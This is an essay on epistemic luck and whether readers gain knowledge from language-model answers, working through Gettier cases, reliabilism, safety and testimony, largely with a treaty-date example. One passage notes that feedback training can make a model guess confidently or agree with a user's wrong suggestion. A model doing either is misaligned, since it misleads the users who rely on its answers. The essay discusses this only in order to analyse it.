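# Epistemic Luck and Whether Language Model Outputs Can Transmit Knowledge

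## Knowledge, luck and how a language model answers

Epistemic luck is luck in how a belief comes to be true. Someone who guesses at a quiz question and happens to be right has a true belief by luck, and nearly all philosophers who study knowledge deny that this person knows the answer. The same issue arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them factual questions and often believe the fluent answers they get. Many of these answers are true, but whether readers gain knowledge from them, or only true beliefs, depends on how the answers come to be true and on what readers base their beliefs on.

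Suppose a user asks a language model what year Russia and China signed the Treaty of Nerchinsk, and it correctly answers 1689. She has never read about the treaty and doesn't check the answer, so her belief rests only on the model's answer. Her belief is true, but it may not be knowledge.

### Why a true belief may fall short of knowledge

The idea that someone with a true belief may still lack knowledge goes back to Plato. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* recounts a passage in the *Theaetetus* in which Socrates describes a jury that reaches the right verdict because an advocate spoke well, or because of hearsay. The jurors' belief is true, but they don't have knowledge. A chatbot's user may be in a similar position, since fluent prose persuades whether or not it is accurate.

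One explanation is that the jurors lack a good reason for their belief. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the modern search for a definition of knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. In an example from that period by the American philosopher Norman Malcolm, a walker believes for no particular reason that a certain gorge will have water in it, and turns out to be right. We would say that he thought so and was right. If he had pointed out that it rained three days ago and that the stream usually runs for at least that long after rain, we would be inclined to say that he knew. This contrast supports the once popular definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The treaty user's belief may well meet that definition if chatbots have given her correct dates before.

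However, the formula fails in a case that Bertrand Russell published in 1948, which *Knowing What Knowing Is* (Hetherington, 2018) retells. You walk past a wall clock that shows 9:12 and believe it is 9:12, which it is. But the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. Your belief is true, and your evidence seems good because you have relied on clocks all your life, but most people hesitate to say that you know the time.

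*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) presented the case that changed the field. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, and he reasoned validly from strong evidence, but he does not know it. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, meaning a justified true belief that is not knowledge because its truth is accidental. Part of Smith's evidence was the president's testimony.

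Gettier's argument assumes only that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. Requiring evidence that rules out all error would block the argument, but hardly anyone has such evidence about clocks, colleagues or treaties, so hardly anyone would know anything about them.

### Harmful and harmless luck

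Not every kind of luck destroys knowledge. If it did, we would know very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a distinction between kinds of luck drawn by the philosopher Mylan Engel, who describes a bank teller who glances up during a robbery just as the robber's mask slips, and recognises the president of the bank. The teller is lucky to have that evidence, but given the evidence, it is no accident that her belief is true, and she plainly knows who the robber is. A user who happens to open a good chatbot rather than a bad one may be lucky in the same harmless way.

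The harmful kind is veritic luck, where a belief is true but could easily have been false given how it was formed. The stopped clock is an example, because if you had walked past a minute later, you would have formed a false belief in the same way.

Environmental luck is a subtler kind, in which a sound method happens to pick out a true case among many misleading lookalikes. The standard example comes from Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming what they pass. He has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and he correctly identifies a barn. Unknown to him, the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. He has not met one yet, but if a facade had stood in that spot, he would have taken it for a barn. Goldman thought that once we hear this, we are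 strongly inclined to take back the claim that Henry knows the object is a barn.

Pritchard (2010), in *Achievements, Luck and Value*, uses an archer to explain how this differs from the clock. In one version, a gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course, a second gust blows it back, and it hits the target. In another, no wind interferes, but every other target the archer might have picked has a hidden forcefield that would have repelled the arrow. The gusts come between the archer's skill and the hit, which Pritchard calls intervening luck. The forcefields don't affect the shot and only make its surroundings unfavourable. Smith's coins case resembles the version with gusts, and Henry's barn case resembles the one with forcefields. Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, treats both as varieties of veritic luck, since both kinds of belief could easily have been false.

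Philosophers disagree about whether environmental luck prevents knowledge. The archer who avoids the forcefields still deserves credit for the shot, so anyone who thinks knowledge is success due to ability has some reason to say that Henry knows. Murata argues that environmental luck does not undermine knowledge in the way intervening luck does. Judgments about Henry also depend on how the story is told. His ignorance looks plainer in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, where facades have already fooled him repeatedly, than it does in the original.

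The dispute bears on chatbots. Imagine a model that gives the right year for Nerchinsk and, in the same assured tone, wrong years for a dozen more obscure treaties. A user who asks it about Nerchinsk is in roughly Henry's position, but it is unclear whether wrong answers to questions she never asked count against the answer she got. Goldman saw this difficulty in his own example. Facades across the road clearly matter to what Henry knows, but it is harder to say whether facades that stood only in Sweden would. Goldman held that a person knows something only if she can tell the actual situation from the relevant alternatives, and he left open whether there is any correct list of those alternatives.

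### Reliability, safety and sensitivity

Three conditions recur in attempts to say what keeps harmful luck out. The simplest is reliability, the share of true beliefs among those that a process produces:

reliability of M = (true beliefs that M produces) ÷ (all beliefs that M produces)

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified, or is knowledge if true, when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of true beliefs can be below 100% but must be well above half, and reliabilists leave the exact threshold vague because the concept of justification is itself vague. They can count only the beliefs the process actually produces, or also those it would produce in other circumstances. They must also decide whether the relevant process is asking any chatbot, asking a particular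 chatbot, or asking that chatbot about treaties, which philosophers call the generality problem.

A high ratio does not exclude luck in the single case. In William Harper's counterexample, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith believes on excellent grounds that Jones owns a Ford. At noon a bomb vaporises Jones's Ford, and at the same moment Jones wins a different Ford in a lottery. An hour later Smith's belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but he does not know that Jones owns a Ford. So a model's accuracy on dates in general, however good, cannot by itself show that the user knows this date.

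The other two conditions concern the single belief and use the idea of a possible world, meaning a complete way things could have been. A close possible world differs only slightly from the actual one: you left the house a minute later, or phrased a question differently. A belief's basis is what it rests on, such as the model's word alone, or its word plus a check. Write B(p, b, w) for "in world w the person believes p on basis b". Safety is then the condition that a belief, formed on the same basis, could not easily have been false:

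for every close world w: if B(p, b, w), then p is true in w

The word has nothing to do here with preventing harm. Sensitivity starts from the other end. It is the condition that if the claim were false, the person would not believe it by the same method m:

for every w among the closest worlds in which p is false: not B(p, m, w)

Your belief about the time fails both tests when the clock has stopped, and so does Henry's belief about the barn. But a golfing example by Jonathan Vogel shows that a belief can pass one test and fail the other. You believe that the seventy-two players in a tournament will not all score a hole-in-one on a certain difficult hole. This belief is safe because it is false only in very remote worlds, but it is not sensitive because you would still hold it in those worlds. Since you surely know that the players will not all score a hole-in-one, the Internet Encyclopedia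 of Philosophy concludes that knowledge does not require sensitivity.

The safety formula above is strict. A weaker version requires only that p be true in the overwhelming majority of close worlds where the person believes it. On that version, you can apparently know before the draw that your lottery ticket will lose, but many philosophers deny that you can know this. The choice between the two versions matters for any source with a random element, because such a source may have a small chance of error on every occasion.

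Avram Hiller and Ram Neta found a different gap in the safety condition. Suppose Smith falsely believes that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Smith does not know that Brown is hopelessly unmusical. Brown does not win in any close world, so Smith's belief is true in all of them and therefore safe, though from Smith's perspective it is true purely by luck. Similarly, if we hold the history of 1689 fixed, "the treaty dates from 1689" is true in every close world, so a user who picked that year by throwing dice would hold a safe belief. The usual repair is to consider also the other answers that the same basis would have produced. Had the dice given 1727, the user would have formed a false belief. Pritchard, one of the condition's main defenders, has since applied considerations of safety to generative AI.

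None of the three conditions is generally accepted. Russell doubted that any definition of knowledge would be, and called knowledge "a term incapable of precision". The conditions are still useful as tests because they reveal different faults.

### Taking someone's word

The treaty user saw nothing for herself and took the model's word, so her case falls under testimony, which is telling someone that something is so as a ground for believing it. Lackey, in *Testimonial knowledge*, notes that philosophers usually understand the term broadly enough to include nods and pointing, so long as someone intends them, or takes them, to convey information. She adds that testimonial knowledge must be based on the testimony and not merely result from it. A user who gets a reply in Portuguese and concludes that the model can write Portuguese has learned this from the reply, but not by taking the model's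 word for it. We can call whatever a model tells people about the world, its work, its reasoning or itself "model testimony" without assuming that the model is a speaker in the full sense.

If a friend tells you that the taco truck is open, nobody disputes that her word can justify you in believing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. If she knows it is open because she has just walked past, her knowledge passes to you, which is called transmission. Generation would occur if a hearer came to know something from a source that did not know it. Some philosophers hold that this cannot happen when the hearer relies solely on a speaker's word (the principle of counter-closure). Others require only the first speaker in a chain to have knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems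 of Testimony*.

### How a model produces an answer

Where could luck enter between the user's question and the reply "1689"? A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest stage of training, the model receives enormous amounts of text and computes, at each point, how probable every possible next token is. The training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Over a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, it works to reduce the sum

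loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, in view of everything before it. Truth does not appear in this formula. Training favours true continuations so far as the training text is true, consistent and plentiful. Histories and encyclopedias agree about Nerchinsk, so a well-trained model will put most of its probability on 1689. For a treaty that only three documents mention, one of them with a misprint, the outcome may turn on which documents the developers happened to collect. Some of this luck is of the bank teller's harmless sort. A sound history of the Russian frontier found its way into the collection, and the model is accurate because of it. The danger lies where training has left only a faint association and the model produces a year regardless.

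When the question arrives, the model computes a score z for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The system then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Raising the temperature, T, makes less likely tokens more likely to be drawn. Suppose, simplifying a little, that at T = 1 a weak model gives 60 per cent to 1689 and 40 per cent to 1727, the year of a later border treaty. Two runs in five will then produce the wrong year, and a user who reads "1689" owes her true belief to the draw. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 69 and 31 per cent. As T approaches zero the system always picks the likelier year, but the model's preference for that year is still slight, and a small rewording of the question could change the answer. A model that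 gives 99.9 per cent to 1689 has a much wider margin. Yet both models print "1689", and there may be nothing on the screen to tell the user which one she is using, just as Henry cannot see behind the facades.

Developers then train the model further on feedback. People compare answers, or automatic checks score them, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. This can remove luck, for instance by making "I am not sure" a more likely answer when the model's probabilities are spread across many answers, but it can also add luck. If graders cannot check a date and prefer a definite year to "I am not sure", training rewards guessing. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. A correct guess has the same origin and differs only in being true. Feedback can also favour agreement, so a user who writes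 "it was 1689, wasn't it?" may get a yes that she would also have got for 1698.

Many current systems may generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct a mistake. They may also use tools such as a calculator, a database or a web search, whose results are added to the text from which the model continues. With retrieval, the answer can depend on a page as well as on the model's parameters. This is often a great improvement, but it also makes Gettier cases possible. Suppose a search returns a badly copied table that lists each treaty beside the year of the one below it, and the treaty below Nerchinsk also dates from 1689. The model reads the table correctly and reports the right year, but its answer is true by accident, as in Gettier's example of the coins in Smith's pocket.

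A model that works without retrieval can instead be right in the way a stopped clock is. Its training text ends at some date. Suppose an officeholder lost the post after that date and has since won it back. If a user asks who holds the office, the model may name the right person, but only because the situation has returned to what it was when the training text ended. Answers about treaty dates do not have this problem because the dates do not change.

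### The model's knowledge and the reader's

Whether the model itself knows that the year was 1689 depends on whether a model has beliefs at all, and on what would count as its reasons. Whether the user comes to know it is a separate question, which depends on her belief, its basis and how easily that basis could have misled her. David Armstrong, an early reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nobody thinks the thermometer knows anything, but a person who reads a good one can know how warm it is. Conversely, an expert may know her subject and still not pass that knowledge on to a hearer, if he would have believed any confident stranger in her place.

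We can therefore ask whether the reader gains knowledge without first settling what goes on in the machine. The machine's workings still matter because they determine how often and how easily its answers go wrong, but what the reader does matters too. Suppose the treaty user finds the same year in a good encyclopedia. Her belief now rests on both the model's answer and the encyclopedia. If the model had sampled 1727 instead, she would have caught the mistake, so whether she ends up with a true belief no longer depends on luck in the sampling.

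## Arguments from reliability: which answers count

People who trust a chatbot often do so because it is usually right. Reliabilism is a philosophical version of this idea. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) compared ways of forming beliefs that intuitively leave them unjustified, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, with ways that justify them, such as perception, memory and good reasoning. The first group often produces errors and the second mostly produces truths, and Goldman proposed that this difference determines whether a belief is justified. The more reliable the process, the better justified the belief. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat thirty yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far off. On this view, a person can have a justified belief without being able to defend it, so a chatbot's user doesn't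 need to understand language models to be justified in believing its answers.

The simplest argument for trusting them takes three lines:

1. A belief that comes from a reliable process is justified.
2. Believing a language model's answers is a reliable process, because most of the answers are true.
3. So a belief formed in this way is justified.

Even if the argument works, it gives the reader justification but not yet knowledge, as Goldman allowed. But the argument has an earlier problem, in its second line.

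### One model, several success rates

Suppose a reader puts 1,000 questions to a model over a year. Nine hundred are common ones, like the date of the Treaty of Nerchinsk, and the model gets 98 per cent of them right. The other hundred ask where some little-read article appeared, and there it gets 50 per cent right. (The figures are invented, and measured error rates vary widely.) If she believes every answer, her overall success rate is

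(900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.50) ÷ 1,000 = (882 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 93.2%

For one of her fifty true beliefs about obscure articles, she asked for the source of a paper on Siberian border posts, and the model gave the right journal and year. Three descriptions of the process fit what she did. "Believing this model" succeeds 93.2 per cent of the time, so her belief looks justified. "Believing this model on obscure citations" succeeds half the time, so her belief looks unjustified. "Believing a model" covers every chatbot on the market and would have some third rate.

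This is the generality problem again, which Goldman noticed in 1979. Only a type of process, which can occur many times, has a success rate, and every episode belongs to many types. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets out two ways of going wrong that Richard Feldman identified. If we describe the process too broadly, we get the no-distinction problem, in which the treaty date and the obscure citation receive the same status even though one seems much better supported. If we describe it too narrowly, we get the single-case problem. "Believing this model about this article on this afternoon" happens only once, so its success rate is 100 per cent if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, and the belief is justified exactly when it is true.

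Another problem with the overall rate is that it depends on what else the reader asks. A specialist who asks the same model 100 common questions and 900 obscure ones gets correct answers only 54.8 per cent of the time (98 + 450 = 548 out of 1,000). If we go by the overall rate, the two readers differ in what they may justifiably believe about Siberian border posts, although they typed the same question and got the same answer. Her other questions seem irrelevant to this one. The rates of 98 per cent for common questions and 50 per cent for obscure ones are the same for both readers, which favours the narrower description. But narrowing has no obvious stopping point, since the model might get 80 per cent of the English-language articles right and 20 per cent of the Russian ones.

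Goldman himself suggested that the relevant processes are content-neutral, meaning that they accept inputs on any subject. He wanted to exclude "believing whatever the Pope asserts", which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but would not, in his view, justify anybody's beliefs. This restriction is too strong for chatbots. It excludes "believing this model on obscure citations", but it also excludes "believing this model" for the same reason, which leaves something like "believing what one reads". The success rate of that process is of little use in deciding whether to trust a particular system.

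### Reliable over a limited range

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, instead keeps the process broad and asks which of its cases we should use to measure how often it succeeds. His main example is a user who cannot see a picture and simply believes an image-recognition system's report that it contains a dog. She may have heard that the system passed its tests, but she knows little else. The developers will quote its accuracy on a set of test images, often above 90 per cent, but those images are a tiny part of what someone could feed into the system.

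Buijsman argues that practically every machine learning system is unreliable over all possible inputs. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, which the system will still usually label. Slight alterations to an ordinary picture of a yellow bus can make a system label it an ostrich. Realistic photographs can also cause errors. When Alcorn and colleagues rotated pictures of vehicles in 2019, the system they tested misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses, labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough. These results are several years old and are weak evidence of how well current systems recognise images, but they illustrate the gap between success on familiar inputs and success on all inputs, on which the argument depends.

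The next premise is that people can nonetheless get justified beliefs from such systems. Buijsman points to cases where the systems work well, such as driver assistance on motorways, or a model that predicts house prices better than people do for the kinds of houses in its training data. If these beliefs are justified even though the systems are unreliable across the full range of inputs, then justification cannot require reliability across that whole range. A sceptic could keep the requirement and conclude that the beliefs are not justified. But the same reasoning would count against beliefs based on human perception, which also fails over a wide enough range of conditions.

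One might reply that we need only describe the process more finely, as "believing this system about upright vehicles". Buijsman's answer is that the leading solutions to the generality problem don't deliver that description:

- Juan Comesaña identifies the process by the evidence on which the person bases the belief. The user's evidence is always that the system reported such-and-such, whether the bus is upright or on its side.
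- Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson go by how ordinary people describe belief formation, on which Jönsson found wide agreement. People would probably answer that she believes it "because the AI says so", with nothing about poses or lighting.
- Jack Lyons goes by the steps of the mental processing, together with any factors that systematically alter it. The system runs the same program on every image, and the user accepts each label in the same way, so easy and hard images again fall under one process.
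- James Beebe does allow finer divisions, since he splits a process wherever a factor makes a statistical difference to its success. But there is always another such factor, and critics have objected that the splitting ends only when one class holds all the true beliefs and another all the false ones.

An example from Lyons shows what is wrong with that last outcome. Someone multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them, which gives the wrong answer except for 2 × 2. If we narrow the process to "adding in order to multiply 2 by 2", it becomes perfectly reliable, but no one would say that this person is justified in believing that 2 × 2 = 4. Similarly, we could divide the hundred obscure citations into the fifty that the model got right and the fifty that it got wrong, and call it infallible on the first group.

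So the range has to be limited by something other than success. Peter Graham's theory limits it to normal circumstances, those in which a process acquired its function. For a trained system, those might be the circumstances covered by its training data, but the data may leave out many normal cases. The designers' intentions are no better a guide, since GPT-3, an early language model, turned out to handle many tasks that its designers probably hadn't planned for. An everyday idea of normality doesn't work either. Buijsman cites a 2018 test in which software that classified faces by gender was right about 99 per cent of the time for white men but only 65.3 per cent for the group on which it did worst. All of these faces were normal in the everyday sense, so a single rate for normal faces would be too low for white men and too high for the other group.

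Buijsman proposes two limits instead. The cases that count must resemble the actual one in content: if the system reports a hammer, we look at other pictures where it reports a hammer, and also at pictures where it should have reported one but missed it. They must also have inputs that resemble the actual input, allowing for plausible changes such as different lighting, but not for a face with a third eye. We then compute the ordinary ratio over this set R:

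local reliability = (cases in R that yield a true belief) ÷ (all cases in R)

The proposal treats our reader's two beliefs differently. For the treaty date, R contains other well-documented dates, and the ratio is near 98 per cent. For the article, R contains other requests about little-read articles, and the ratio is near 50 per cent. Her true belief about the article is therefore not justified, however good the model is at everything else. This result seems right to me, and it doesn't depend on what other questions she happened to ask.

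Two difficulties remain, the first of which is how to measure resemblance. For tables of figures or images, a program can add up the differences feature by feature, scaling each by how much that feature usually varies. For sentences, it is less clear what to add up. "When did Russia and China sign the Treaty of Nerchinsk?" differs by one word from the same question about the Treaty of Kyakhta, and by nearly every word from its Portuguese translation. If a model consistently gets the Nerchinsk date right but guesses at Kyakhta, whether its Nerchinsk answer counts as reliable depends on which of these questions we treat as close. The second difficulty is that Buijsman gives no exact size for the range, only that it should be reasonably large but not too large.

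The other difficulty is that a method can be reliable by luck. David Henderson and Terence Horgan imagine Fortuna, who saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, so she now takes every yellow building for a barn. By chance she is in a district full of barn facades where all the yellow buildings, and only those, are real barns. Her method never fails there, but her beliefs don't seem justified. Buijsman therefore adds a condition against luck to the theory's account of well-formed belief, requiring that the local reliability not be accidental. He suggests that training on similar cases can make it non-accidental, but leaves a full account of the condition to later work.

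### Success rates change over time

A range of cases must also cover a specified period. Buijsman mentions systems that forecast demand for products accurately until the covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. The forecasts became inaccurate even though the systems had not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a general version of this problem to Matthew Frise. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so a reliabilist must decide which years count towards the reliability of believing them.

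The process that produces a chatbot's answers may change while the chatbot's name stays the same. In *Chatbot Epistemology*, Schneider calls this the challenge of diachronic justification. A finding that a system is reliable does not automatically hold after an update changes its parameters, and users may not notice the update. Suppose a model answers 98 per cent of common questions correctly for eleven months, and a faulty update then lowers its rate to 70 per cent for December. With equal use each month, its rate for the year is about 95.7 per cent, which overstates how reliable it is for someone who uses it in December.

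### How anyone could tell that a model is reliable

Goldman's theory requires a process to be reliable, but doesn't require anyone to have shown that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne to illustrate a mistake people can make when they try to find out whether a process is reliable. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. After many such observations, she concludes that the gauge is accurate, though she has never checked the tank any other way. A user who asks a chatbot for fifty dates, believes all fifty, and counts fifty successes has made the same mistake.

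Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, discuss where better evidence could come from. They focus on computer simulations, whose calculations have far too many steps for any human to follow. Philosophers call such processes epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation. Nobody could justifiably believe the results if justification required inspecting every step. They depart from Goldman by adding that researchers who call a method reliable must be able to give reasons, and that those reasons must rest on reliable methods. For example, a simulation that starts from random numbers is no more reliable than the generator that supplies them.

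They name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán has since extended the theory beyond simulations to other algorithms, but these sources apply unevenly to language models. Verification checks that a program correctly carries out its mathematical model. It could show that a language model's software computes next-word probabilities correctly, but not that the most likely words are true. Validation compares results with the world, as tests of factual accuracy do, but such a test supports relying on the model only for uses similar to the test. If a test had nine common questions for every obscure one, our model would score 93.2 per cent, but a specialist would learn very little from that score.

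Robustness analysis looks for a result on which differently built models agree. Durán and Formanek give the example of two epidemic simulations for Italy, one that represents individual people and another that represents populations in cells on a map. Because the simulations differ so much in structure, their agreement is some evidence for the result. But two chatbots that agree on a citation may have learned it from the same web page, in which case the second chatbot's answer adds almost no evidence.

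A good track record can also mislead. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because a velocity value was too large for the space its guidance software allotted to it. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls that engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path. In Buijsman's terms, the software was reliable over one range and the engineers used it in another.

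Durán discusses the rocket in reply to Paul Humphreys, who thinks that a reliabilist should consider how serious errors are as well as how many there are. A face-recognition system may identify thousands of suspects correctly and then place one innocent person at a crime scene. Humphreys holds that an error this serious is enough reason to stop calling the system reliable, even though it barely changes the success rate. Durán answers that such errors occur when one of the supports for reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Formal verification, for instance, would have caught the fault in the rocket's software. Durán's reply helps developers know where to look, but it is less help to a reader who has a single answer and cannot tell whether it is one of the rare serious errors.

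### The reader is part of the process

Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the computer process. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the process must include the person who forms the belief. They describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while an operator who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another.

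In our example, a reader who believes all the model's answers is right 93.2 per cent of the time. Suppose a librarian uses the same model, accepts its answers to common questions, and looks up every obscure citation in an error-free catalogue. She believes 900 common answers, of which 882 are true, and the 50 citations that the catalogue confirms. She is therefore right about 932 of 950 answers, or about 98.1 per cent of the time.

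This objection partly follows Goldman, who tentatively confined the process to events inside the believer's nervous system. But we cannot ignore the source. Sanford Goldberg, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, imagines a speaker whose observation falls just short of justification and a hearer who takes her word for it. The hearer handles the testimony properly, but his belief is no better justified than hers. We should therefore assess the whole process, from the model producing the answer to the reader accepting it.

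Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate rises with the stakes. They use a well-known example in which you drive past a bank with a long queue on Friday and remember that it opens on Saturdays. We may say you know it will be open tomorrow if depositing your cheque late would mean a small fine, but expect you to check if it would be disastrous. On this view, a 98 per cent success rate might be enough for a treaty date in a quiz but not for a drug dose. Many philosophers deny that practical consequences affect knowledge, and would say that the stakes change only how much checking is sensible before you act. Either way, most users cannot measure success rates themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to test systems together with the people who will use them.

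### Reasons the reader can give

Many philosophers think that reliability is not enough, because the believer also needs reasons that she can recognise as reasons. Laurence BonJour's character Norman is perfectly reliable as a clairvoyant but has no evidence that he has this power, or that anyone could. He finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and reliably formed, but BonJour judges it unjustified. Someone who had never heard of chatbots and believed the first one they used would be much like Norman. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this internalist standard to knowledge as a whole, arguing that a reflective grasp of reasons can explain how humanity accumulates knowledge, but reliability alone cannot.

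Schneider judges chatbots by both standards and finds that they fail both. She wrote most of the article in August 2024, about the systems of that time, and she says any verdict must be relative to a particular system. Her evidence against their reliability is that they hallucinate and that nobody can follow their inner workings. Hallucinations do count against reliability, but how much depends on how often they occur and on which questions, and she gives no rates. Opacity doesn't count against it, because, as she explains herself, a reliabilist thinks you know there is a cup in your hand even if you have no idea how your visual system works.

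Her internalist case is stronger. It requires the user, or experts whom the user has reason to trust, to be able to tell how the system generated an answer, what reasons lay behind it, whether anyone has tampered with it, and how to trace a mistake. Hardly any user can do this, and Schneider doubts that the experts can. But this is a lot to ask. When a friend tells you that the taco truck is open, you have reason to believe her because she has usually been right about such things, even if you can't say how her memory works. A reader who has checked a model's dates against encyclopedias has a similar reason to believe the next date, though not the next obscure citation.

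A reader's knowledge can also remove her justification. If our reader has heard that chatbots invent citations, she has a defeater, which is information that removes her justification for believing the reference to the article on border posts. Goldman's 1979 theory already covered such cases, because it included a condition that a belief loses its justification if another reliable process available to the person would have led her to give it up. Checking the catalogue would not have led our reader to give up her belief, since the reference was correct, but heeding the warning would have.

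### Reliable and still lucky

Even if we knew the right range, period and reader, a reliable process could still produce a belief that is true by luck, as Henry's eyesight did among the barn facades. Kelly Becker, whose proposal the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, therefore requires both a reliable process and a further condition on the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Goldman's own account of knowledge combined the two in 1986.

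Two models can each get half of the hundred obscure citations right in different ways. The first has firmly learned fifty of them, so it always gives the correct reference for those and is always wrong about the rest. The second has a faint association with all hundred and gives the correct reference for each on about half of its runs. A reader who gets a true answer from the first model would have got it again if she had asked a minute later, whereas a reader who gets one from the second gets it by chance. The same difference can arise at higher success rates. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time may be wrong about the same 18 common questions in every 900, or it may have a 2 per cent chance of error on each of them, much as every lottery ticket has some chance of winning.

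We could tell the two models apart by narrowing the range once more, to repeated runs of the same question. The first model's rate for a citation it has learned is then 100 per cent, and the second's is still 50. But we would then be asking whether this answer could easily have been wrong, instead of how often the model is right.

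## Arguments from safety: could the answer easily have been false

A model can be right 98 per cent of the time and still come close to being wrong on the one occasion when someone relies on it. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses this possibility to argue that trusting a chatbot does not give people knowledge. He accepts that its answers are probably true, so he has no quarrel with the success rates that matter to a reliabilist. His argument runs roughly as follows:

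1. We can appropriately rely on something only if the outcome we rely on it for is safe, meaning that it could not easily have failed to occur.
2. Knowledge likewise requires a basis on which the belief could not easily have been false.
3. A source can have a high success rate and still be unsafe.
4. Generative AI is such a source, because it is indifferent to truth.
5. So nobody gains knowledge by trusting generative AI alone.

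The word "alone" matters because Pritchard allows that a person can gain knowledge with a model's help if she also has independent support for the output.

### Parachutes and lottery tickets

Pritchard starts from the trust we place in people to inform us, which involves expecting them to believe what they tell us. He thinks a model has no beliefs and so cannot deserve this kind of trust. It might still deserve the kind we place in a car or a parachute, which is mostly a matter of relying on it to work.

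Pritchard's main example is a parachute that opens on 99 per cent of jumps but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails every time someone pulls the cord. He thinks we should not trust it, because we care about how easily a bad outcome could happen as well as how probable it is when we assess a risk. A car that usually starts in the morning, but only barely, is untrustworthy for the same reason.

Pritchard's parachute example doesn't clearly separate safety from probability. He says that skydivers carry a second parachute to make sure that a failure could not easily occur, not because the first has a low success rate. But the second parachute also lowers the probability of death. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently of the other, both fail together once in 10,000. Few people would jump with a one per cent chance of death, whatever the mechanism, so a skydiver who cared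 only about the probability of dying would also carry two.

The lottery is a better example. Suppose you believe that your ticket has lost, purely because the odds against it were 14 million to one. You also believe a football score that you read in a respected newspaper. If the paper misprints one score in 100,000, your belief about the score is about 140 times more likely to be false than your belief about the ticket. Yet most people would say that you know the score and do not know that the ticket has lost. The belief about the ticket must therefore lack something other than high probability. Pritchard's explanation is that a few coloured balls need only have fallen slightly differently for you to be wrong about the ticket, whereas a respected newspaper goes to great lengths to print results correctly. He adds that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket because of the odds,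 without looking up the result.

One might object that a misprint also needs only one wrong keystroke. Pritchard would have to reply that the keystroke would not be enough, because an editor would probably catch it. How easily an error could have occurred therefore depends on the safeguards against it, and we can ask what safeguards apply to a chatbot's answer.

Some philosophers deny that a process can be reliable without being safe. Pritchard mentions Orestis Palermos, who has argued that reliability can imply safety if we don't define it purely by statistics. If a reliable process must succeed in circumstances that could easily have arisen, as well as in the actual ones, then its beliefs are mostly true in close possible worlds. Buijsman's local reliability partly meets this condition, since it counts plausible variations on the actual input. Pritchard doubts such claims but replies that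 they do not affect him, because he grants only that models are reliable in the statistical sense. This reply is fair, but it leaves open the possibility that some models are also reliable in the stronger sense on some questions, which we can find out only by examining the models.

### Ninety-seven correct answers in a hundred

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the strict version of safety "strong" and the version that requires truth in only an overwhelming majority of close worlds "weak". *Luck and normative achievements* (Guindon 2025) follows Pritchard's earlier work in setting out a mixed version, which requires truth in most close worlds and in all of the closest ones. The three versions can give different results for a chatbot's answers.

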